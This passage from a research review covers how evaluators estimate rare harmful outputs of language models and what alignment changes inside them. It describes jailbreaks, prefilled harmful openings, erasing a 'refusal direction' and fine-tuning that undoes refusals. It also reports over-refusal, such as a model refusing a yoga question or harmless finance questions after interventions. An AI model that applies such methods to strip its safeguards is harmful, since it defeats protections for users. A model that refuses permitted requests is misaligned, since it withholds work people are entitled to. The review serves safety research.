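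In one set of experiments, tests that checked only the greedy answer wrongly indicated that alignment and knowledge removal had succeeded. Ordinary sampling recovered much of the toxic or supposedly removed text.

### Estimating rare responses with fewer samples

Direct sampling is expensive. Testing 313 requests with 10,000 samples each takes 3.13 million responses per model, and the judge has to score all of them. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events. They draw responses from a modified copy of the model that gives harmful responses more often, then correct for the difference. With $k$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_k$ from the copy, the estimate is

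$$\hat{q}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{\tilde{\pi}(y_i \mid x)}\, h(x, y_i)$$

where $\pi$ is the original model and $\tilde{\pi}$ is the copy. The fraction is the weight of a response. If the original model is 1,000 times less likely than the copy to produce a response, that response counts as one thousandth of a harmful response. Harmless responses add nothing to the sum.

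Suppose there are only two harmful answers to a request. The original model gives them probabilities of 0.00008 and 0.00002, so the query risk is 0.0001. The copy gives each a probability of 0.1, so their weights are 0.0008 and 0.0002. A typical set of 1,000 samples from the copy contains about 100 of each, and the estimate is

$$\frac{100 \times 0.0008 + 100 \times 0.0002}{1{,}000} = 0.0001$$

With 1,000 samples from the original model, an evaluator would see no harmful response about 90 percent of the time. The standard error of the importance-sampling estimate is about 0.000008, or 8 percent of the true value. Direct sampling would need about 1.7 million samples for the same precision. In practice, importance sampling saves far fewer samples because the weights of real responses vary widely.

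The ideal copy would produce only harmful responses, in the same proportions as the original model does. Every weight would then equal the query risk, so one sample would be enough. Sampling from this distribution is not practical, so Angell and colleagues compared candidate copies on 10 percent of the requests and selected the one closest to the ideal. A copy that produces more harm is not always better, because as it moves further from the original model, its typical harmful responses may become ones that the original would hardly ever write.

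The estimator is correct on average over many runs, but a single run can also be badly wrong when the copy rarely produces a harmful answer that makes up much of the original model's risk. Suppose the example has a third harmful answer, with a probability of 0.00005 under the original and 0.00001 under the copy, which raises the true query risk to 0.00015. About 99 percent of sets of 1,000 samples would miss this answer, so the estimate would usually be near 0.0001. In the remaining 1 percent, the answer's weight of 5 would raise the estimate to about 0.005, more than 30 times the true value.

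Importance sampling with 1,000 samples per request mostly agreed with direct sampling with 10,000. Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples for comparable estimates, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate risks of around 1 in 10,000. With 500 samples, it estimated a risk above zero for more requests than direct sampling did with 1,000. On leading but harmless questions, it estimated rates of flattery and made-up facts at least as accurately as direct sampling at every sample size.

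These comparisons provide little evidence about the smallest risks. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which 10,000 direct samples contained no harmful response, because those requests had no reference value above zero. The reference values are also uncertain when harm is rare. If one of 10,000 responses is harmful, the 95 percent confidence interval for the query risk runs from about 0.0000025 to 0.00056. The judge's errors also affect the results, because the estimator predicts how often the judge would call a response harmful. Angell and colleagues did not test the estimator on reasoning models or on conversations with several turns.

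### From one request to many

An accurate estimate for one request may not hold when the request is reworded. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests, and found that paraphrasing could change the query risk by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand.

The highest of 25 noisy risk estimates is likely to be too high, so the researchers also sampled directly from the model on 100 of the requests. With 100 responses to each request's original wording, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful response to 11 percent of the requests. With the paraphrase that had the highest estimated risk, the share was 61 percent. It rose from 5 to 31 percent for Phi-4 and from 17 to 64 percent for Qwen2.5-7B.

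A developer has to consider the combined risk of all the requests that users will send. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the query risk an elicitation probability and apply it to any behaviour, not only harmful answers. If users send $n$ requests once each, the probability of at least one harmful response is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} \big(1 - q(x_i)\big)$$

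A few requests can account for most of the total risk. Suppose ten requests in a million have a query risk of 0.01 and the rest have a risk of one in a billion. The total risk is about 9.7 percent, nearly all of it from the ten. A test of a few hundred requests would probably include none of those ten.

Jones and colleagues therefore forecast the highest risks in a large set of requests from those in a small one. They convert each query risk to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln q)$, which rises with the risk. Results from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggest that the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score is roughly linear at the top of the range. Let $q_n$ be the risk that only one request in $n$ exceeds, and $\psi_n$ its score. Then

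$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\psi_n + b \quad\Rightarrow\quad -\ln q_n = e^{b/a}\, n^{1/a}$$

where $a$ is negative. They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the small set.

For example, suppose one request in 100 has a risk above 0.000001 and one in 1,000 has a risk above 0.0001. If $q_n$ is the risk that one request in $n$ exceeds, then $-\ln q_n$ falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or to about two thirds of its value, when $n$ grows tenfold. If each further tenfold increase has the same effect, one request in 10,000 will have a risk above about 0.002, and one in 100,000 a risk above about 0.017.

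Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using two Claude models from 2024 and their base models. From sets of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude because some were much further off. The method underestimated the risk in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted one distribution to all the scores.

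The forecast assumes that the small set comes from the same distribution as the requests users will send. Angell and colleagues made similar predictions with their own estimates, using 30 percent of 7,725 paraphrases to predict the highest risks among the rest, and their predictions were close. However, they split the paraphrases at random, so versions of the same request probably appeared in both parts. Risks for entirely new requests could be harder to predict.

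### Reading a known text's probability from the logits

Most of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues used the probability of one fixed harmful text, or of an informative word within it, because sampling enough responses to measure the overall probability of a harmful one took too much compute. An evaluator can calculate the probability of a fixed text or word exactly, without generating anything.

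Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, used the same calculation to measure how much of a book a model has memorised. They gave the model a passage of 100 tokens and calculated the probability that it would follow the first 50 with exactly the next 50. The model processes the whole passage at once, and its logits at each position give the probability of the token that actually comes next. Researchers add the logarithms of these probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves, because the product can be too small for a computer to store accurately.

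Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1 percent chance of generating it, which corresponds to an average probability of about 0.87 per token. A model from 2023 had a 35 percent chance of generating one sentence from *The Great Gatsby*, so reproducing it would take fewer than three attempts on average. They tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books and found that most models had not memorised most books, although Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely.

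A harmful answer can be worded in many ways, unlike a memorised passage, so the probability of one wording is only a lower limit on the query risk, and usually a very low one. Fixed texts are therefore more useful for comparing models or requests than for estimating the total risk.

What an evaluator can measure therefore depends on access to the model.

| Access | What it allows | Main limitation |
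|---|---|---|
| Sampled responses only | Counting harmful responses and setting an upper limit on query risk | Rare harm takes thousands of samples per request |
| Probabilities for text the evaluator supplies | The exact probability of a known response | Other harmful wordings do not count |
| Weights | Importance sampling and comparison with the base model | Outsiders can do this only with open-weight models |

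Prefilling lets evaluators measure what follows a particular opening. Angell and colleagues suggest that future versions of their method might need only prefilling and output logits instead of the weights. For a model that users reach through a provider's interface, the provider would still have to offer both. Evaluators cannot score a harmful answer they already have if the interface reports probabilities only for text the model has just generated. If it reports only the few highest-ranked tokens at each position, the calculation stops at the first token outside that list. Outside evaluators would then have to go back to drawing many samples.

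## What remains inside the model: recognition, willingness and knowledge

Repeated sampling can show that a model still gives harmful answers, but not what inside the model produces them. Researchers often conclude from such results that the knowledge remains in the model. That conclusion can mean four different things, and each needs its own evidence.

| What may remain | Typical test |
|---|---|
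| Recognition that a request or response is harmful | Train a simple classifier on the model's internal states, or ask the model to label requests |
| The disposition to refuse | Count refusals before and after a change to the internal states |
| The ability to produce a harmful response | Score the model's responses when it does not refuse |
| Correct facts | Compare the model's answers with known answers |

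A model can have recognition, willingness or knowledge without the other two. For example, it may label a request for fake product reviews as harmful and still write them, or it may write a fluent guide with most of the details wrong.

### Recognition in base models

In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's ability to recognize harmful requests comes from safety training. They recorded the model's internal state at the last token of each request, layer by layer, and trained two simple classifiers to tell harmful requests from ordinary ones using these states. They tested base and aligned models from five families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

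Before the first layer, the classifiers did little better than chance. Their accuracy approached 80 percent after that layer and exceeded 95 percent a few layers later. They did about as well on base models as on aligned ones, so this form of recognition comes from pretraining.

The classifiers may have partly learned differences in style, because the harmful requests came from published test sets while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the ordinary ones. High accuracy also shows only that the model's internal state contains information that distinguishes harmful requests from ordinary ones. The model may not use that information when it responds.

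Zhou and colleagues looked for what alignment added by applying the model's last layer to states from the middle layers, which converts those states into tokens. In aligned models, harmful requests produced words with a negative tone in the middle layers, and later layers turned these into the opening of a refusal. Base models did not show this pattern. Zhou and colleagues conclude that alignment connects a distinction the base model already makes to a suitable first token.

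Among seven models, those whose middle layers produced more consistent words for harmful requests also complied less often. The correlation was −0.52 for direct requests and −0.81 for requests designed to bypass the safeguards. With so few models, the weaker correlation could easily be due to chance.

### A direction that governs refusal

A model's internal state at each token is a list of numbers, often several thousand, which researchers treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged the states for harmful instructions, did the same for harmless ones, and took the difference:

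$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

Suppose each state had only two numbers, with averages of (5, 2) for harmful instructions and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The difference would be (4, 0), so only the first number would separate the two groups. In a real model, the direction usually combines many numbers.

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model's internal states, they found one direction that largely controlled refusal. The models refused far fewer of 100 harmful instructions when the researchers erased this direction, and refused even harmless instructions when they added it. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

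Erasing the direction had little effect on general tests. Llama-3-70B's score fell from 79.9 to 79.8 percent on MMLU and from 91.2 to 90.8 percent on school mathematics. Scores on TruthfulQA fell by 1.0 to 3.5 percentage points in the largest model of each family, perhaps because its questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation are close to topics that models refuse to discuss. A model's tendency to refuse therefore seems largely separate from its general knowledge.

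Erasing the direction produced harmful responses to only 4 to 23 percent of requests in another test set when the three Llama-2 models also received their standard written safety instructions. Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof and warn that it may not apply to larger or proprietary models. They also leave open whether the direction represents refusal or something else, such as "harm" or "danger".

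Later work tried to separate these meanings. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and another for refusal at the tokens that follow it. After a jailbreak (a method of getting round a model's safeguards) had suppressed the refusal, the model could still represent the request as harmful.

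This fits two earlier results. In one small model, Arditi and colleagues found that a jailbreak reduced the strength of the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless requests. Zhou and colleagues could still distinguish jailbreak requests from ordinary ones in the early layers, although the jailbreaks' unusual wording may have made this easy.

### Different refusals and a shared control

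More than one direction can control refusal on its own. *Minionese* also describes work by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), who found families of such directions that form cones with several dimensions.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and other non-compliance. Some concerned safety, and others incomplete questions or tasks the model could not do. For each category, they computed a direction from the difference between average states, as Arditi and colleagues had done.

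The directions differed considerably. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, the cosine similarity between two of them was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for missing information.

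Removing the safety direction was more selective. Most safety refusals disappeared, but the models still declined about 30 to 50 percent of requests in categories unrelated to safety. Joad and colleagues then broke the internal states into smaller features and found a core set shared by many kinds of refusal, plus others specific to a topic or style. The single direction found by Arditi and colleagues therefore controls refusal effectively but does not describe the whole mechanism.

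### Recognition during a harmful response

Aligned models refuse much less often once a harmful answer has begun, but their internal states still contain evidence of harm. Zhang and colleagues studied 30,000 conversations, a third of them harmful, and recorded internal states at every 25th token over the first 500 tokens of the response. Each time, they read the state at the last token of the response so far and at a copy of the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn, which they inserted at that point.

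In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, harmful and harmless conversations were hard to tell apart at the start of the response. As the response grew, they became more clearly separated at the inserted tokens and less clearly at the last response token. Across several model families, a linear probe, which classifies a state using a weighted sum of its numbers, was over 99.5 percent accurate at the inserted tokens.

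Zhang and colleagues attribute this to refusal training, in which models learn to refuse immediately after these marker tokens. The markers may therefore accumulate evidence of harm from the preceding text. A longer harmful response also contains more evidence, but this alone would not explain why the last response token became less informative.

A provider can use the probe to stop a response partway through. When Zhang and colleagues started Gemma-2-9B-IT's responses with 500 tokens of harmful text, the probe stopped at least 99.7 percent of them in each of four test sets. It also worked on a DeepSeek model that often failed to refuse even after the researchers reinserted the marker tokens. That model's internal states therefore still distinguished harmful text from harmless text, although its tendency to refuse was weak.

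The signal also persisted after further training. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2 and Llama-2 on harmful responses, the probe still stopped about 90 percent of harmful continuations for Gemma-2 and close to 100 percent for Llama-2.

A simpler version, which needs no probe, inserts the marker tokens at regular intervals, lets the model write up to 20 tokens, and ends the response if the model starts to refuse. With this check, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95 percent of the time, even after 500 tokens of harmful text.

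The probe rarely made errors on harmless requests. With Gemma-2, it flagged 0.4 percent of responses to harmless requests containing alarming words, and no more than 1.8 percent on any of seven ordinary benchmarks. But a low error rate can still matter when harmful responses are rare. If 1,000 of a million responses are harmful and the probe wrongly flags 0.3 percent of the others, it will stop about 3,000 harmless responses. Even if it catches every harmful one, three quarters of the responses it stops will be harmless.

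The method also requires access to the model's internal states and, like refusal-gated decoding, works only while the provider controls the model. Some harmful text may reach the user before the next check. The harmful text for the stopping tests came from a single fine-tuned GPT model, so the results may not hold as well for other styles of writing.

### Toxic components that training leaves in place

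Recognition and refusal do not explain how a model produces harmful text. Lee and colleagues studied this for toxic language in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They used DPO to train a model to write less toxic text and traced the change to its neurons, the small units that make up part of each layer.

"A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms: A Case Study on DPO and Toxicity" concluded that DPO left the neurons that promote toxic words in place and made them less active by changing weights in earlier layers. Changing a small number of weights could bring the toxic text back.

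*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) tested how much of DPO's reduction in toxicity comes from changes in the activity of toxic neurons. In several models, the researchers set these neurons to their post-DPO activity and left the rest of the model unchanged. This reproduced only 2.5 to 24 percent of the reduction, depending on the model. The toxic components can therefore remain after training, but most of DPO's effect comes from changes elsewhere in the model.

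Both studies concern offensive language. They show that a model can remain able to produce text it now avoids, but they do not test whether it retains facts that someone could misuse.

### Finding the weights behind harmful responses

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the individual weights a model needs to produce a harmful response. They pruned selected weights, or set them to zero, and tested which abilities remained. The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

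To choose the weights, they first measured how each one affects the probability of known harmful responses. For a request and its response, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(\text{response} \mid \text{request})$$

and the score of a weight $W$, averaged over the examples, is

$$I(W) = \mathbb{E}\left[W \,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W}\right]$$

Setting the weight to zero changes the average loss by about $-I(W)$. Suppose a weight of 0.5 has a gradient of −0.02. Its score $I(W)$ is −0.01, so setting it to zero raises the loss by about 0.01 and makes the harmful response about 1 percent less probable. A negative score therefore marks a weight that supports harmful responses.

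Some of these weights also support ordinary abilities. To preserve them, Orgad and colleagues calculated a second score for each weight on 412 ordinary instructions, this time ignoring the sign, and kept every weight that ranked highly. They pruned only the remaining weights that mattered for harmful responses.

The pruned weights made up about 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of each model, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion. After pruning, the models often went back to refusing even when a harmful answer had already begun. When the researchers also disabled refusals, the pruned models often produced repetitive or incoherent text instead of a usable answer.

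The size of the effect depended on the test. In the hardest condition, the researchers disabled refusals and also fixed the start of each response. On requests from the same source as the pruning examples, the average StrongREJECT score fell by 82 to 95 percent, while accuracy on trivia questions fell by no more than five percentage points. On requests from HEx-PHI, which the researchers had not used to choose the weights, Llama's score fell only from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46. Pruning greatly weakened the ability to produce harmful responses but did not eliminate it.

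Two controls suggest that the choice of weights mattered. Pruning the same number of random weights of similar size had almost no effect, and pruning the next-ranked weights reduced harmful responses by less.

The effect also transferred between types of harm. Pruning weights chosen from malware examples also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. Orgad and colleagues removed requests that belonged to both the pruning and test categories, so shared examples are unlikely to explain this. The sets of weights for different harms overlapped substantially with each other but hardly at all with the weights for trivia questions.

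Refusal was also concentrated in fewer layers than harmful generation. Changes within a block of adjacent layers, 11 to 16 percent of the model's total, could disable refusal, but no similarly small group of layers accounted for harmful generation. In the two Qwen models, even pruning within half of the layers did not reproduce the full effect on harmful generation.

### What the pruned models could still do

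Orgad and colleagues then asked the pruned models to label requests as harmful or harmless and to explain why harmful requests were dangerous. At first, the models refused nearly all requests for an explanation, so the researchers started the responses with fixed text to test the underlying abilities. The table gives results before and after pruning. The trivia test used no fixed openings.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
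|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of responses (0 to 1) | 0.55 → 0.04 | 0.17 → 0.00 |
| Harmful requests labelled harmful | 99% → 100% | 99% → 90% |
| Harmless requests labelled harmful | 2% → 32% | 0% → 8% |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |
| Trivia questions answered correctly | 68% → 64% | 69% → 65% |

The models lost much more of their ability to produce harmful responses than of their ability to recognise harm or answer factual questions. But the abilities were not perfectly separate. The pruned Llama model labelled almost a third of harmless requests as harmful, and its refusal rate on harmless personal finance questions rose from 2.3 to 70.1 percent. The Qwen models usually answered these questions but often began with an apology.

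Factual knowledge was much harder to isolate. Orgad and colleagues used the same method to look for weights that support correct answers to 1,000 trivia questions. In all three models, pruning these weights lowered factual accuracy but also reduced harmful responses roughly in proportion. This suggests that facts depend on weights that many abilities share, although the experiment tested general trivia rather than dangerous technical knowledge.

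Fine-tuning provided further evidence that pruning had left much of the knowledge intact. After training on a small set of harmful examples, the pruned models regained much of their ability to produce harmful responses. Such a small set could hardly have taught them all the relevant facts, so the weights probably still contained much of that information. However, the recovery was incomplete, and some of the new responses had the form of a harmful answer without its useful content.

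### How safety training changes the weights

The pruning results also show that alignment made the ability to produce harmful responses more separable in Llama-3.1-8B, which tests of ordinary refusals would miss. Orgad and colleagues call an ability separable if they can prune it with little loss of other abilities. When trivia accuracy was allowed to fall by up to five percentage points, pruning reduced harmful responses by 92.2 percent in the aligned model but only 47.5 percent in the base model.

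The researchers followed this change through training using the openly released checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. The table gives the largest percentage reduction in harmfulness for a loss of at most ten percentage points in trivia accuracy. The researchers fixed the start of the responses in both conditions, but disabled refusals only in the versions with instruction training.

| Training stage completed | Refusals active | Refusals disabled |
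|---|---|---|
| Initial pretraining | 47.1 | – |
| Mid-training | 54.7 | – |
| Long-context training | 77.6 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.4 | 38.5 |
| DPO | 98.0 | 94.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1 | 95.6 |

After supervised fine-tuning, pruning worked mainly by making the model refuse more often, so its effect was much smaller when the researchers disabled refusals. After DPO, pruning also made the model less able to produce a harmful answer. A ten-point loss in accuracy is substantial for these models, though, because even the best answered only 45 percent of the trivia questions correctly.

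If alignment changed only the choice of opening tokens, it should not affect how easily researchers can separate the weights behind harmful responses. This separability changed at the DPO stage, which is evidence against the claim that alignment is entirely superficial. Chen and colleagues reproduced most or all of alignment's effect on harmful responses by changing only the last layer. Their result is compatible with the new one because a superficial change may be enough to make a model refuse direct requests, even though real training also changes deeper parts of the network.

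This reorganisation made the weights that generate harmful responses easier for researchers to isolate, but the model could still produce such responses about as well as before. With refusals disabled and none of these weights pruned, its harmfulness score was 0.60 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.64 after DPO and 0.62 after reinforcement learning. The study therefore supports the claim that harmful abilities survive alignment, but contradicts the claim that alignment leaves the underlying weights essentially unchanged.

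The cause of the reorganisation is less certain. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had instruction training but no explicit safety training, showed much less separability than the other aligned models when the researchers disabled refusals, which suggests that safety training plays a role. However, the Qwen base models were already highly separable while refusals were active, which Orgad and colleagues attribute to examples of refusals in their pretraining data. Separability also increased with model size. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that they would need a controlled training experiment to isolate the effect of DPO or safety training.

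### Fluent answers and correct answers

A harmful-response rate does not measure whether the responses are correct. The StrongREJECT scoring guide rewards specific and convincing answers, so a detailed but false answer can score highly. An answer's presence in the output distribution doesn't show that the model knows it is correct, because a softmax also gives false statements some probability.

The probability of a correct answer has two parts:

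$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{answers}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{answers})$$

Refusal training can lower the probability that a model starts to comply without changing the probability that a compliant response is correct. In the earlier example with three openings, the trained model began to comply with probability 0.0034. If 60 percent of its compliant responses were correct, about one sample in 490 would contain a correct answer. If only 5 percent were correct, about one in 5,900 would.

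When Arditi and colleagues erased the refusal direction, MMLU and mathematics scores changed little, which suggests that a model can lose its refusals and remain accurate. However, those tests consist mostly of questions the model would have answered anyway. Arditi and colleagues also cite evidence from Souly and colleagues that some jailbreaks reduce a model's general performance. An incorrect answer given after a refusal is bypassed may therefore result from damage caused by the method as well as from a lack of knowledge.

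Orgad and colleagues disabled refusals in Qwen2.5-14B by removing a large number of weights, which also damaged the model's explanations of why requests were harmful. The explanations were still coherent, but some were wrong. For example, the model objected to a request about pirating software because "pirate software" might mean games about pirates.

Automated scores also did not capture differences in content between the original and pruned models after both had been fine-tuned on harmful examples. Given a request for a tool that writes fake business reviews, the original model described the tool's technical features in detail and scored 0.95. The pruned model gave only a name and a one-sentence description but still scored 0.81. Given a request for a poem praising a genocide, the pruned model condemned the genocide instead, yet it scored 0.47 and the original model scored 0.36.

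Orgad and colleagues therefore used a second judge, which rated how useful each response would be to someone with harmful intentions. The original models' responses had a median score of 9 out of 10. The pruned models' responses scored between 1 and 4 more often than the original models' responses did. The judge did not test whether the instructions would work.

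## Training that reaches deeper and lasts longer

Ordinary refusal training gives a model little practice at stopping a harmful answer it has already begun. Some newer methods provide that practice, while others change the order of the training data, disturb the model's internal states during training, or have the model state a decision before it answers. Most of these methods lower harmful-response rates further than ordinary refusal training does, but several also make the model refuse more harmless requests. Later fine-tuning can undo refusals within a few steps, so researchers have also looked for ways to make refusals last.

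### Recovery examples

Qi and colleagues build each recovery example from a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The model receives the request and the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, and learns to continue with the refusal. Training minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

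The second term covers harmless requests $x'$. The model generated the target responses $y'$ before this training, so the term discourages changes in its ordinary behaviour. Qi and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2. They set $k$ to zero half of the time, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise to a random number from 1 to 100.

In each training example, a harmful answer breaks off and a refusal follows without any transition, a pattern that ordinary training data lack. The loss covers only the refusal tokens, and the harmful tokens serve as context. Training therefore makes a refusal more likely after harmful text, and it makes the harmful continuation less likely because the two compete in the same softmax.

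Qi and colleagues could not add the examples to the original training of Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model, because Meta has not published the full alignment procedure. Instead, they fine-tuned the finished model on 256 of the examples. The table gives harmful-response rates in percent.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens fixed | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| 10 harmful tokens fixed | 51.5 | 2.9 |
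| 20 harmful tokens fixed | 56.1 | 3.4 |
| 40 harmful tokens fixed | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Varied decoding settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Varied decoding settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3 | 1.0 |
| Optimised text added to the request, HEx-PHI | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Optimised text added to the request, AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |

The KL divergence from the base model also became much larger over the later tokens of harmful answers, so the training changed the part of the distribution it was meant to change.

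The tests with varied decoding settings are a better measure of query risk than the tests with fixed openings, because the model begins each response itself. Sampling still produces compliant openings, but the trained model seems to return to a refusal more often afterwards. The benefit depends on the requests, though. The harmful rate was still 11.3 percent on HEx-PHI and 1.0 percent on MaliciousInstruct, another set of harmful requests. Recovery examples helped less when the request contained optimised text, which stays in the model's context throughout the response.

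The training slightly reduced the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on AlpacaEval, a general test of instruction following, from 51.8 to 49.5 percent. AlpacaEval contains mostly ordinary requests, so it would not show whether the model had begun to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Recovery training changes the weights, unlike the probe that Zhang and colleagues use to stop harmful responses. The training therefore still works when someone else runs the model, as long as they do not train it further.

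### Failures in the middle of a response

Recovery examples place the harmful text at the start of the response, but the experiments on interrupted refusals showed that a model can also produce harmful text after a long, proper refusal. Lyu and colleagues therefore train on partial responses that begin as refusals and become harmful at different points.

Their method borrows from adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs chosen to make it fail. For each request, they build a set $\mathcal{A}$ of 32 partial responses and find the one from which the current model is most inclined to continue harmfully. The model then learns to refuse from that point:

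$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(r \mid s^*)\big], \qquad s^* = \arg\max_{s \in \mathcal{A}} \Phi_\theta(s)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the measure introduced earlier, which compares the probability of a harmful continuation with that of a refusal. Lyu and colleagues use each continuation's average log-probability per token, since longer texts would otherwise look less probable. They compare the harmful continuation with the most probable of four short refusals.

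Suppose that, after one partial response, the model gives the harmful continuation an average log-probability of −0.7 per token and the best refusal −2.3. The difference, $\Phi$, is 1.6. If the values after another partial response are −1.2 and −0.9, $\Phi$ is −0.3, so training uses the first partial response. The choice changes as the weights change, so training keeps targeting the model's current weak point. A second loss term on harmless instructions again protects ordinary behaviour.

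The next table compares this method with recovery examples. Each cell gives the percentage of HEx-PHI requests on which the model continued without refusing, first after 25 harmful tokens and then after 100.

| Model and position of the harmful text | Recovery examples | Worst-state training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, start | 3.8 / 20.9 | 6.5 / 21.2 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, middle | 18.4 / 34.3 | 2.7 / 5.9 |
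| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, start | 1.3 / 29.0 | 1.6 / 23.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, middle | 18.3 / 35.3 | 1.9 / 10.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT, start | 7.1 / 22.6 | 13.8 / 29.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT, middle | 13.2 / 24.8 | 0.3 / 6.6 |

Recovery training transfers partly to failures in the middle of a response. There, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully on 77 to 86 percent of requests after further training on ordinary refusals alone, compared with 18 to 34 percent after recovery training. Worst-state training lowers the rate much further. At the start of a response, the two methods perform about equally on Llama-2, while worst-state training does better on long openings for Llama-3.1 and worse on openings of every length for Gemma.

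Both methods also weaken as the harmful text grows. Lyu and colleagues trained with 50 harmful tokens in every example, and the rates for harmful text at the start rise steeply between 50 and 100 tokens, from 4.2 to 29.0 percent for Llama-3.1 with recovery examples. The number of harmful tokens in the training examples therefore still matters, even for a method designed to work at any position. This number also affects the comparison between the methods, because the original recovery examples had random lengths of up to 100 tokens and might have worked better on long openings.

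Scoring by refusal phrases probably inflates all of these rates, but both methods were scored the same way. Lyu and colleagues also tested four methods that alter the request, using 200 requests from the HarmBench test set. The most effective one produced harmful responses to 34.5 percent of requests before worst-state training and 2.5 percent after. That test started from the released Llama-2-7B-Chat, so it does not show that worst-state training works better than recovery examples. Lyu and colleagues present the method as a first implementation of the idea, not a finished defence.

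### Learning from easy pairs before hard ones

DPO's loss includes harmful answers as the rejected responses, so training can directly lower the probability of their later tokens. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) ask whether the order of the preference pairs affects how well DPO does this.

They first had to clean the data. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a widely used set of preference pairs, a judge model rated 82.2 percent of the preferred responses unsafe, because annotators had marked the safer of two responses even when both were harmful. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 87.2 percent of the rejected responses were safe, because the preferences often reflected helpfulness. DPO on such pairs may train a model to favour a helpful answer over a refusal. Filtering for pairs with a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one left only 10,931 of 92,840. Mislabelled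 pairs could weaken refusals under any training method.

The method, called Staged-Competence, then ranks the pairs by difficulty for the particular model. The unaligned model answers each request, and a separate encoder turns this answer $\hat{y}$, the safe response $y^+$ and the unsafe response $y^-$ into vectors $e$. The difficulty score is

$$m = \cos(e_{\hat{y}}, e_{y^+}) - \cos(e_{\hat{y}}, e_{y^-})$$

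A high score means that the model's answer already resembles the safe response, so the pair is easy. Training goes through three stages, from the easiest third of the pairs to the hardest. Within each stage, the share of pairs available at step $t$ of $T$ is

$$c(t) = \sqrt{(1-c_0^2)\,\frac{t}{T} + c_0^2}$$

with $c_0$ = 0.01. Half of the pairs are available after a quarter of the steps, and the rest enter more slowly. At the end of a stage, the trained model becomes the reference model for the next one.

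Changing the reference model restores the strength of the DPO updates. Each pair's update is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta M)$, where $M$ is how much the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses has grown relative to the reference. At the start of a stage, $M$ is zero and the factor is 0.5. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the factor falls to about 0.05 once $M$ reaches 30, so training on that pair has nearly stopped. A new reference resets $M$ to zero and the factor to 0.5. This is consistent with Kumar and colleagues' curves, where the gap jumps upward at each change of stage and ends about 2.5 times as large as under standard DPO.

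To measure depth, they compare the probability of each token of an unsafe response before and after alignment:

$$\delta(t) = \log \pi_{\mathrm{unaligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

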